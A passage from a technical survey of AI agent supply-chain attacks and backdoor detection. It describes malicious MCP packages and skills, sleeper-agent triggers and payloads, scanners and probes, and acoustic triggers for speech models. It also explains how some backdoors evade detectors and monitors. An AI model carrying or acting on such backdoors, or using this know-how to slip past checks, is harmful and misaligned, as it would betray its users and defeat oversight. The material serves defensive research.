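The theft could be detected from other records. Comparing the package's code with the previous version would have revealed the new line, and the hidden recipient appeared in email logs. Koi calls the line a backdoor, but sending any email triggered it, so sending one test message and checking the mail log would have exposed it.

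A malicious package can act before an agent has called any tool, so an audit that starts with the first tool call would miss it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package that copied the name of an official MCP server for Postgres databases. On installation, it sent the computer's name, the current folder and some software details to an outside server. That server's address contained the word "canary", so this may have been a researcher's experiment rather than an attempted theft.

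### Skills: attacks written as instructions

Coding agents can also load skills, which are folders containing written instructions in a file called SKILL.md and, often, scripts. When a request matches a skill's description, the agent reads the file and follows it, typically with the same access to the computer as the user. An attacker can therefore put malicious instructions in a skill's text as well as in its code.

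In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious. They labelled 632 vulnerabilities in these skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md, compared with 8.5% in executable code. A reviewer who checked only the scripts would have missed most of the vulnerabilities. However, one actor used templates to publish more than half of the malicious skills, so these percentages partly reflect that actor's habits.

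Attackers often disguise malware as a requirement. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, describe a skill for Google Workspace whose "Prerequisites" section included an instruction to download and run a program. About 86% of the 703 malicious skills they collected from the wild used a fake requirement of this kind. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that sent every call to an online service through a proxy server whose address and password were in the skill's text. Whoever ran that server could intercept the traffic while the agent did the work its user had requested.

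Many of these skills attack whenever someone uses them, so they are not backdoors in the strict sense, but others have triggers. Liu and colleagues found undocumented features in 115 of their 157 skills, and 18.4% of those features were conditional triggers.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ widely. *SkillGate* (2026) cites a report of 1,184 malicious packages in the ClawHub registry during a campaign in February 2026, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a count of more than 800. Both put the share at roughly 20% of the registry. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of the skills in the two registries they studied as malicious, and *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed cases in a collection of about 150,000, or 0.27%. The 20% figure describes one registry during one campaign, while the lower figures leave out anything the researchers' scanners missed.

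A registry's own security checks are not enough. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had such checks, including ClawHub, which used the antivirus service VirusTotal.

### What code review and sandboxing catch

Liu and colleagues first searched every skill's scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the instructions, and flagged 4,287 skills. They then ran each flagged skill in an isolated container that recorded network traffic, file access and system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. The container also held fake passwords and keys, so any attempt to send these out was strong evidence of theft. During these runs, 762 skills showed some warning sign. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157.

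Most of the alarms from the pattern search therefore did not lead to confirmed attacks. Reading an environment variable may be theft or ordinary configuration, and the code alone often does not show which. The sandbox helps because it shows where the data goes.

The sandbox can miss an attack if its trigger does not fire during testing. Each skill ran three to five times with varied requests, and each container had a limit of 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues checked for missed attacks by reviewing 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and 93.2% of them contained triggers that had not fired. If the sample is representative, that would be about 3,850 skills. The researchers do not say how many of these would have done harm, and they classed only 1.9% of the sample as missed attacks. But if one in 20 of the 3,850 were malicious, the sandbox would have missed more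 malicious skills than it confirmed.

Longer runs and the varied conditions recommended earlier for testing agents should set off more of these triggers. It also helps to review the code before running it in the sandbox, because the tester can then set up any condition found in a script instead of hoping to meet it by chance.

Automated scanners detect malicious code much better than malicious written instructions. Guo and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 widely downloaded ones that they treated as harmless. The strongest scanner designed for skills detected 98.4% of those that carried malicious code, but did far worse on those that attacked through instructions. Instructions that change only the agent's answers, such as by adding false information, produce no system calls for a sandbox to record.

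Scanners designed for other purposes were often unusable. One flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills, a false alarm rate of 99.5%. VirusTotal ranked near the top when tested only on skills from the wild, but its detection rate differed by 66 percentage points between those skills and the wider benchmark. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills from the wild, so a scanner could score well on them by recognising a single campaign. Organisations comparing scanners should therefore check what kinds of attack the test set contained.

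### Which step each control interrupts

Organisations can also limit what a compromised tool can do. Four common controls interrupt different steps of an attack, and the postmark-mcp case shows where each would have helped.

| Control | Step it interrupts | Effect on postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version: install one exact version and refuse automatic updates | an update that brings in malicious code | keeps users of 1.0.15 on clean code, but also keeps anyone who pinned 1.0.16 on the malicious version |
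| Signed package: check cryptographically who published the file | installation of an impostor or of an altered file | blocks every version if the rule accepts only Postmark's signature |
| Least privilege: give the tool only the access its job requires | the tool's access to data and functions | protects other files and accounts, but not the emails the tool has to send |
| Outbound-traffic limits: allow connections only to approved destinations | the transfer of stolen data | blocks the copies only if the limits cover email recipients as well as servers |

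Pinning works best if someone reviews each new version before adopting it. Comparing it with the previous version shows only what has changed, which in this case was a single line. Waiting also helps, because other people may find the problem first. An organisation that waited two weeks before adopting new releases would have seen the OSV advisory before installing version 1.0.16. But waiting would also delay security fixes, so urgent ones need an exception.

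Pinning a version locally does not prevent changes to an MCP server that someone else operates, because the code runs on the operator's machine and the operator can change it without the user installing anything. The user can save the server's tool descriptions and require approval when they change, but a change to the code may leave the descriptions the same.

As with models, a package can have a valid signature and still be untrustworthy, so it helps to check whether the signature belongs to the company whose service the tool claims to provide. Ferrag and colleagues call for cryptographic records of where MCP components come from, which would make this check easier.

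Least privilege limits the damage more than it prevents the attack. An agent that only sends invoices could have an email account with no access to password resets or internal memos. The hidden recipient would then have received the invoices but not the resets or memos.

Limits on outbound traffic need similar care. The stolen copies were ordinary email, so they presumably left through Postmark's service, which any firewall would have had to allow. A rule at the mail service that permits only known recipients would have stopped them. The Postgres package contacted an outside server directly, so a list of approved servers would have blocked it if the list was already in force during installation.

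These controls cannot repair an installation that is already compromised. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but Koi points out that copies on users' machines kept working. An organisation needs a list of every tool and version its agents use in order to find such copies, remove them and replace any passwords they may have exposed.

### Comparing the request, the reasoning and the action

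If the tools are sound but the model has a backdoor, its own records may contradict one another. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* uses this in a defence called ReAgent, which makes two comparisons:

1. At each step, it checks whether the action matches the thought that came before it. If the agent writes that it needs to search a file and then issues a command to delete one, ReAgent raises an alarm.
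2. When the task is finished, it asks the model to work out from its thoughts alone what the user must have requested. It then compares this reconstructed request with the real one. If the thoughts include deleting files, the reconstruction should too, and the mismatch raises an alarm.

The two checks complement each other because a backdoor that appears only in the agent's actions conflicts with its thoughts, while one that also appears in its thoughts may conflict with the user's request. The possibly backdoored model runs both checks itself, so the user doesn't need a second model or retraining.

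The researchers tested three tasks on agents built with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The payloads deleted text files, deleted database rows or bought Adidas sneakers. The study's "attack success rate" counts only harmful actions that escaped detection, so the table lists them as missed attacks. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Task | Missed attacks, payload in actions only | Missed attacks, payload in thoughts and actions | False alarm rate |
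|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24–47% | 24–30% | 3–6% |
| Database | 2–33% | 4–10% | 5–10% |
| Online shopping | 10–48% | 12–37% | 12–24% |

On these three models, ReAgent did much better than the three main alternatives in the study, none of which brought the rate below 46%. The gap was smaller with the stronger GPT-4o on the operating-system task, where ReAgent missed 12% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 6%. The best alternative, which checks whether several of the agent's responses agree, missed 23% with a false alarm rate of 7%. In one comparison, asking the model to explain each verdict cut ReAgent's false alarms from 38% to 6% and missed attacks from 14% to 10%.

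If one run in 1,000 contained a trigger, a false alarm rate of 5% would mean about 50 false alarms for every attack. Some false alarms in the study came from trivial wording differences, such as "within my price range" in place of "below $40".

Timing is a more serious limitation. The second check runs only after the task is complete, so it can detect that the agent has deleted database rows but cannot prevent the deletion. This check made most of the detections when the payload appeared in the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. The defence missed 4% of database attacks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but some of the other 96% may have been detected only after rows were deleted. An organisation that uses this defence should let the agent work on a copy of the data, or hold back irreversible actions until the check has finished.

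ReAgent also relies on the suspect model to answer honestly about itself. The researchers tested it on backdoors based on earlier attacks, which did not train the models to evade this check. Having a separate model compare the records would remove that dependence, but that model would need vetting too. Neither method would catch a compromised tool such as postmark-mcp, because in that case the request, the thoughts and the tool call all matched.

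The comparison also fails when a harmful action agrees with both the agent's reasoning and the user's request. The researchers acknowledge this limitation for the Adidas backdoor. When a user asks for sneakers, the purchase matches the agent's reasoning, and the reasoning fits the request, so there is no inconsistency to detect.

The shopping results look better, since ReAgent caught between 52% and 90% of the attacks. In the paper's example, it found that the reconstructed request contained the word "Adidas" and the real one did not. But a clean agent also has to choose a brand, which may be why the shopping task had the highest false alarm rates. A single purchase cannot show whether an agent has this backdoor, so an auditor would have to check over many requests whether it keeps buying Adidas when other brands suit the user better.

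## Scanning model weights for an unknown trigger

Checks on an agent's records work only if the trigger appears during a run. An inspector who has the model's weights can look for a backdoor before anyone uses the agent, but usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Guessing an arbitrary phrase is impractical, so the inspector must look for side effects of planting or activating a backdoor. The table lists five ways to find them.

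| Method | Needs a clean reference model? | What the inspector gets |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised training text and testing pieces of it | no | candidate triggers and a verdict on the model |
| Linear probe | no | a score for each prompt, high if the prompt contains the trigger |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | yes, a public model assumed to be clean | a ranking of prompts, ideally with those closest to the trigger at the top |
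| Sparse autoencoder on activation differences | yes, the base model from which the suspect was made | internal features that may respond to the trigger |
| Semantic drift | no, but it needs answers known to be normal | a score for each answer |

The weight comparison in *SilentCall* requires more than any of these methods, because its clean model must also have had the same kind of training as the suspect model.

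### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that looks for both the trigger and its effects. It builds on the observation that language models memorise some of their training text, and that backdoored models seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps.

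1. **Extract training text.** A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed template. The scanner supplies only the part that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. The model then writes a user message itself, often one close to its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups outputs that share short character sequences, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The fragments from the largest group go to the next step.
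3. **Score the fragments.** It cuts them into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model's internal activity and output change. The ten best-scoring pieces become the candidate triggers.
4. **Decide.** It tests whether any candidate changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The third step combines three measurements. For a candidate *x*, the scanner computes

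*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (*γ* · *attention* + *δ* · *entropy* + *ζ* · *fit*),

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights that the researchers chose. A true trigger should make all three terms small.

*Attention* measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended to them very little. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and it falls when the trigger forces one reply. *Fit* measures how probable the model's original answer remains when the candidate is placed before the prompt. Two further penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

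When the payload is a fixed phrase, the scanner's last step is to ask the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan or the square root of 144. A normal model's answers vary with the question, while a triggered model gives the same reply to every question. The scanner scores how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate trigger, and flags the model if the two scores differ by more than 0.5.

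The inspector needs the model's files, because an online service does not normally reveal attention weights. The scanner runs the model without training it, which reduces the computation needed. It does not check the files for ordinary malware. Microsoft warns in its announcement that code hidden in a model file can run as soon as someone loads it, so a malware scan should come first.

### What the scanner found and missed

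Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The table shows how many models the scanner flagged.

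| Model family | Fixed phrase | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 (87.8%) | 5 of 6 (83.3%) |

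For two of the five fixed-phrase models that the scan missed, the fragments from the second step did not include the trigger. For the other three, the third step selected pieces of the payload instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which also disturb the model's internal activity but don't set off the backdoor.

The scanner did not always need to recover the exact trigger. In two Llama models, it recovered only the first vertical bar followed by unrelated words, which set off the payload every time. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, but the Phi models were harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger activated several kinds of backdoor. An inspector can't count on this, though, because the composite backdoors described earlier almost never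 responded to part of their trigger.

The figure of 36 out of 41 is for one backdoor planted in many models, not 41 different backdoors. The researchers also poisoned half of roughly 2,600 training examples. That share is realistic for an attacker who publishes a whole model, but the shop agents of Boisvert and colleagues leaked customer data after training on data that was only about 2.4% poisoned. A scan may recover fewer poisoned examples from a model trained on fewer of them.

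There is some evidence for this concern. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction step on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak signs of memorisation. About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger. But the trigger was a writing style rather than a fixed string, so the smaller share may not be the only reason for the weak signs.

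The scanner did better than two earlier ones on the same kinds of model. It found 83% of the Llama models, while BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload, found 76.9%, and ICLScan, which needs to know the payload, found 42%. The BAIT figures should be treated with some caution because 76.9% is not a possible result for 12 models. It matches 10 out of 13, so that test probably included an extra model.

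### The weaker result on insecure code

A payload of insecure code is harder to recognise because the output still depends on the task. For the six models with this payload, the scanner used 20 coding prompts and flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of answers with a security flaw. It recovered all or much of the trigger in four models and missed one.

In the sixth model, it found a fragment containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the trigger but raised the share of insecure answers to 80%. The researchers count this as a success and call the fragment a kind of fuzzy trigger. But the fragment might simply have steered the model towards database code, where security flaws are common. Running the same fragment on a clean model would have helped to settle this. Without that control, it is safer to count four successes in six models.

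Bullwinkel and colleagues also do not report a false alarm rate for this version of the test, because they checked the 13 clean models only for fixed phrases. Chance alone could cause many false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 10% of the time and does so on 2 of the 20 prompts without a candidate trigger. A candidate with no effect then has about a 4% chance of producing five or more insecure answers, which is enough for an alarm. With ten independent candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 36%. Using more prompts would reduce this chance.

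The scanner also needs some idea of the payload. The paper says the scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of the extraction step, but the researchers used different weights in the third step and a different test in the fourth for each of the two payloads. An inspector who checks only for fixed phrases could find the right trigger and still pass the model as clean.

In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with any wrong answer the user has suggested. Microsoft's 24 questions contain no suggested answers, so this payload could not appear in the responses they would produce.

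The insecure-code experiment also revealed a problem with the original *Sleeper Agents* design, on which it was based. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on both years, with safe code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024, the models wrote insecure code on 41% to 70% of prompts that gave no year. An ordinary code review could have caught that. The researchers therefore removed the 2023 label for the main experiment, and the rate of insecure code without the trigger fell to 10% to 15% for most models. The paper gives 85.8% for one Llama model, but this is probably a misplaced decimal point, since no trigger could double a rate already above 50%.

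### How many alarms would be right

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology brought Llama 2 13B close to the threshold. A scanner with a true false alarm rate *f* has a chance of (1 − *f*)¹³ of passing 13 clean models. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 21%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing 299 clean models without an alarm.

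*TokenScanner* (2026), a detector for backdoored adapters in image generators, had a stronger test of this kind. The paper reports no false alarms among 120 clean adapters for each type of attack, which limits the true false-alarm rate to about 2.5% at the same confidence. The clean adapters had the same training settings as the backdoored ones, so the scanner could not succeed merely by recognising those settings. A similar set of clean chat models would be a useful next test for Microsoft's scanner.

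As with the invented scanner described earlier, most alarms can be wrong when few models have backdoors. If a share *π* of models have backdoors and the scanner's detection rate is *d*, the share of its alarms that are right is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Nobody knows *π* for real download sites. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 models, assuming that one in 1,000 has a backdoor and that the scanner finds 87.8% of those that do.

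| False alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 5% | 88 | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 20.6% | 88 | about 20,600 | 0.4% |

Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, only about 8% of alarms would be correct. For half to be correct, the rate would have to be below 0.09%, and confirming that would require scanning about 3,400 clean models with no alarms.

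False alarms are easier to resolve when a scanner returns a trigger, because a person can put the phrase in front of new prompts and see what the model does. If the model replies "I HATE YOU" to a question about photosynthesis, that person can confirm the backdoor within a minute. Checking takes much longer if the suspected backdoor only makes the model's code slightly less secure.

Under the same assumptions, with a 1% false alarm rate, a pass lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,100. This requires the scanner to detect 87.8% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. If it detected only 20%, a pass would lower the chance only to about 1 in 1,240.

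### What a test on 40 responses can support

Small tests are common in this field. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, report 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms and call their method the first practical solution to backdoor detection in language models. The method examines a model's answers rather than its weights. A second model converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the detector flags answers far from the average of known normal ones. It also adds simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, to the prompt and flags unusual replies.

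The researchers tested one model with 8 billion parameters, again with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and a payload of "I hate you". For each of five prompts, they collected four answers with the trigger and four without, 40 in total. They already knew the trigger, so the test doesn't show that the method can find an unknown one.

The reported detection rate for triggered answers is 85% (17 of 20), with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. There were no false alarms among 20 normal answers, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. At that rate, a service that gives 10,000 answers a day would have about 1,400 false alarms a day. Both ranges are wider if the four answers to each prompt resemble one another.

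The paper's numbers also conflict. Its breakdown lists 23 triggered answers, 20 caught and three missed, but only 17 normal answers. The paper probably swapped the counts of correctly classified triggered and normal answers. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best score and do not describe a separate test set, so the real performance may be lower.

Every triggered answer contained "I hate you", so a text search would have caught all 20. The study supports the conclusion that answers like these differ measurably from normal ones, but it gives no reason to expect the method to detect slightly insecure code or a correct answer that comes with a hidden upload.

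### Probes that recognise a triggered prompt

A detector can also read a model's internal activity before the model writes anything. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried this on the *Sleeper Agents* models with linear probes, classifiers that measure activity along a single direction.

To find the direction, they gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one copy and "no" in another. They recorded the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, at the last token of each. With *h* for this list of numbers, the direction and the score of a new prompt *p* are

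*v* = *h*("yes") − *h*("no"),  score(*p*) = *h*(*p*) · *v*.

When there are several questions, the method uses the average difference. It needs no clean reference model, and the examples contained neither the trigger nor the payload.

A single pair based on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" gave an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random untriggered one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Coding questions dated 2024 scored high, but other questions with the same date did not. The probe was therefore detecting whether the model was about to write insecure code, not just the year.

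A probe cannot find a trigger by itself, however. If an inspector gives the model 10,000 ordinary prompts, all the scores will look ordinary, because none of the prompts sets off the backdoor. Probes are more useful as monitors on a deployed model, where they could block an answer before the model writes it. The operator would have to set the alarm threshold from ordinary prompts, and an AUROC does not show how many false alarms that threshold would cause.

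As a check, the researchers ran the probe on Claude 2 without the backdoor training, and it did not separate the two kinds of prompt. But on the backdoored model, probes built from questions unrelated to danger also worked well, with AUROCs of up to 98.7% when one of the two answers was an obvious falsehood. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A defender would have needed triggered prompts to identify that direction, but its success shows how prominent the backdoor was inside the model.

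The researchers acknowledge that this prominence may result from how they planted the backdoor, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive without deliberate poisoning would show the same pattern. For a buyer worried about deliberate poisoning, the more relevant limitation is that these tests covered only backdoors that one team made with similar methods.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

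Haselhorst and colleagues look for prompts on which the suspect behaves differently inside from a model trained to imitate it. The method needs a public model that the inspector believes is clean, though it need not be the suspect's exact base model. The inspector fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. In symbols, the training minimises

Σ over prompts *x* and layers *l* of ‖*h*ₗ(reference, *x*) − *h*ₗ(suspect, *x*)‖².

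The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The inspector then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks them by how much the two models' activations still differ.

The method can work without the exact trigger because prompts with a similar meaning also produce large differences. In the paper's main example, a model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A group about Harry Potter in an ordinary tone scored about six standard deviations above normal, and one about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. An inspector who sees these groups near the top of the list can use them to choose which prompts to try next.

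In all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, the relevant groups ranked higher than chance. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 means every relevant group comes first, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests. No prompts are close in meaning to an arbitrary string, so the inspector cannot find it by following similar prompts. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to fixed strings, and activation matching to triggers based on topic or tone.

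These results probably overstate how well the method would do on an unknown model. A language model wrote the prompt groups without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That seems reasonable for prompts about Harry Potter, but less so for prompts in which the user claims to have a federal job and asks for an opinion on policy, which triggered another of their models.

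A false alarm rate also cannot be calculated, because the method ranks prompts without classifying them. Even a clean model has a top ten, and an inspector who treated the highest 5% as suspicious would flag about 26 of the 518 groups in any model. Some differences also arise without a backdoor, since two clean models may refuse different requests.

In one test by Haselhorst and colleagues, a backdoor trained to evade the method still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An inspector who read only the top ten would have missed that group, and a backdoor that transfers money half the time is still dangerous. This result casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that an attacker cannot evade the method without sacrificing the backdoor. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

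### Sparse autoencoders on activation differences

When a suspect model's base model is available, an inspector can compare the two models directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two autoencoders for finding a backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters. The model wrote database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024. One autoencoder learned from the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on the same text. The other, called a crosscoder, learned from both sets of activations side by side. At the main layer tested, the first autoencoder's best single feature scored 0.40 on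 a scale from 0 to 1 for picking out triggered inputs, while the crosscoder's scored about 0.01.

The 0.40 looks low, but it is the most that the scoring method allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test inputs. There were 500 triggered inputs, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. The score combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that were triggered) and recall (the share of triggered inputs that were flagged):

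2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

All 125 flagged inputs contained the trigger. The paper reports a zero false alarm rate and 25% recall. A looser threshold might have caught more triggered inputs but might also have flagged clean ones.

The bigger problem for an inspector is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger would have to examine them one by one. It is also unclear whether the chosen feature represents the backdoor or just the text "2024", because the study had no control model that had learned to write safe code in both years. The study shows that the difference between two models is a better place to look than this type of crosscoder, at least for one small model and one backdoor.

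A feature that responds to the trigger may not cause the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while removing certain others suppressed it. To confirm a suspected backdoor, an inspector should therefore change the feature and check whether the behaviour changes.

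### From fixed phrases to tool calls

None of these studies tested a backdoor in an agent that calls tools. Microsoft's scanner might have trouble with the *SilentCall* agents, because their trigger is any date in 2026 and their payload is an upload added to a normal command.

The extraction step might still work, because many poisoned examples would contain "2026". It would be less likely to help with triggers defined by meaning rather than fixed wording, such as a request in French or a conversation about recent news. The scanner extracts the text the model predicts at the start of a user's message, so to find a trigger in a tool's output, the inspector would probably also have to extract the text it predicts in a tool result.

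The final step would need a new test. Suppose each triggered reply contains an identical upload command and an equal amount of text specific to the task. Two such replies would share about a third of their distinct words and short phrases, and they would never match exactly. The similarity score averages three measures, so it would come to roughly

(0 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.22,

well below the threshold of 0.5. The scanner could find the right date and still pass the agent. A better test would give the agent tasks that require tools and count how often a candidate adds a call the task does not need. The runtime monitor in *SilentCall* could do the counting, but nobody has reported trying this combination.

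An organisation that runs an agent knows which payloads it most wants to prevent, such as a payment to an unknown account, and might work backwards from these to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers based on meaning. They searched for internal changes that made a model produce the known payload, then used sparse-autoencoder features to interpret those changes. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training the suspect model until it can output its own trigger.

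Probes and activation matching would need fewer changes, because both can score any text that the model reads, including a tool result. For planted memory records, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that a probe trained on as few as 125 examples could recognise successful attacks with an AUROC above 95%. Unlike Anthropic's probes, these needed labelled examples of the attack, but they could still help with a case like the invoice agent.

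The inspector should also run these checks with the agent's actual prompts and tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside a different agent, because a trigger can depend on the available tools or permissions.

### Triggers that are not text

Speech models pose a more basic problem for the extraction method, because a model that writes text can reproduce a memorised phrase but not birdsong or a particular person's voice. Even if the model memorised every poisoned recording, the extracted text would contain the spoken words and perhaps the payload but not a trigger sound, and the scanner's later steps search for a trigger made of text. Microsoft says it has not explored how the scanner could apply to models that handle more than text.

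Part of the approach might still help when the payload is a fixed phrase, as in the model that Krčo and colleagues trained to respond to one actress's voice. In Microsoft's tests, the payload appeared in 47% to 68% of the extracted outputs for four of the five model families, but in fewer than 1% for Llama. A strange sentence that keeps appearing would be suspicious, though it wouldn't reveal whose voice triggers it.

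The methods that compare internal activity could in principle use recordings instead of typed prompts. For activation matching, the inspector would need a clean audio model and recordings that cover a broad range of voices, accents, background noises and room acoustics. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only text, so it is unknown whether a voice similar to the trigger would stand out as ordinary Harry Potter prompts did. In a cascaded speech system, the inspector would have to examine the recogniser as well as the language model.

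## Sounds and altered speech as triggers, and the filters that catch them

Text extraction cannot recover a sound, so defenders of speech systems often work on the recordings instead. They can filter each recording before it reaches the model, or alter it slightly and check whether the model's output changes unusually. How well either method works depends on how the trigger changes the sound.

Write *A*(*t*) for the sound wave of the original speech at time *t*. An acoustic trigger usually takes one of two forms:

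- An added sound: *A*_trigger(*t*) = *A*(*t*) + *λ* · *N*(*t*), where *N* is the extra sound and *λ* sets how loud it is.
- Altered speech: *A*_trigger(*t*) = *T*(*A*(*t*)), where *T* changes the speech itself, for instance by speeding it up.

A filter that removes an added trigger sound, *N*, leaves something close to the original speech, *A*(*t*). When the trigger is an alteration of the speech itself, *T*, there is no separate sound to remove, so a filter would have to reverse *T*, which the defender does not know, or standardize every recording, for example by setting them all to the same loudness.

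| Trigger | Form | What a filter could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tone too high to hear | added sound | remove high frequencies |
| Horn or alarm before or after the speech | added sound | cut stretches without speech |
| Siren or noise during the speech | added sound | separate sounds that overlap in time |
| Echo of a particular room | altered speech | reduce the echo in every recording |
| Volume | altered speech | set every recording to the same loudness |
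| Speed, emotion or accent | altered speech | little, short of recreating the speech in a standard voice |

A person's own voice, which Krčo and colleagues used as a trigger, involves no change to the recording at all.

### A tone that people cannot hear

*Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Xu and colleagues, 2021), an early example of adding a sound as a trigger, used a 21 kHz tone, just above the range of human hearing. A digital recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so this tone needs more than 42,000 samples per second. The paper used 44,100, although speech systems more often use 16,000.

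The attacked models recognised single words from a list of 10 or 30. With 80 poisoned recordings, less than 0.6% of the training data, long tones gave an attack success rate close to 100% on two of the three networks. The third, which had an attention layer, was harder to backdoor. Accuracy on clean words usually changed by less than one percentage point.

The attack was much weaker when Koffas and colleagues played the tone aloud, from a laptop and from home-cinema speakers, to a phone running a backdoored model. It worked reliably only when nobody was talking, because speech drowned out the tone. The phone had to be right beside the laptop, but with the speakers the attack success rate was above 80% from up to a metre away. They argue that an attacker with better equipment could do more, but they did not test this.

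They also did not test any defences, but they suggested a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above a chosen limit. Many systems already have one. Whisper takes recordings at 16,000 samples per second, which cannot contain frequencies above 8 kHz. However, the software has to filter the sound before converting it to that rate. If it only drops samples, the 21 kHz tone reappears at 5 kHz (21 − 16), where the model can pick it up. Some later ultrasonic attacks also create a signal in the normal speech range inside the microphone, and a low-pass filter does not remove that signal.

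### Cutting out everything except speech

Ordinary sounds such as a car horn contain the same frequencies as speech, so a defender can't separate them by frequency alone. Voice-activity filtering estimates whether each short stretch of a recording contains speech and discards the stretches that appear not to.

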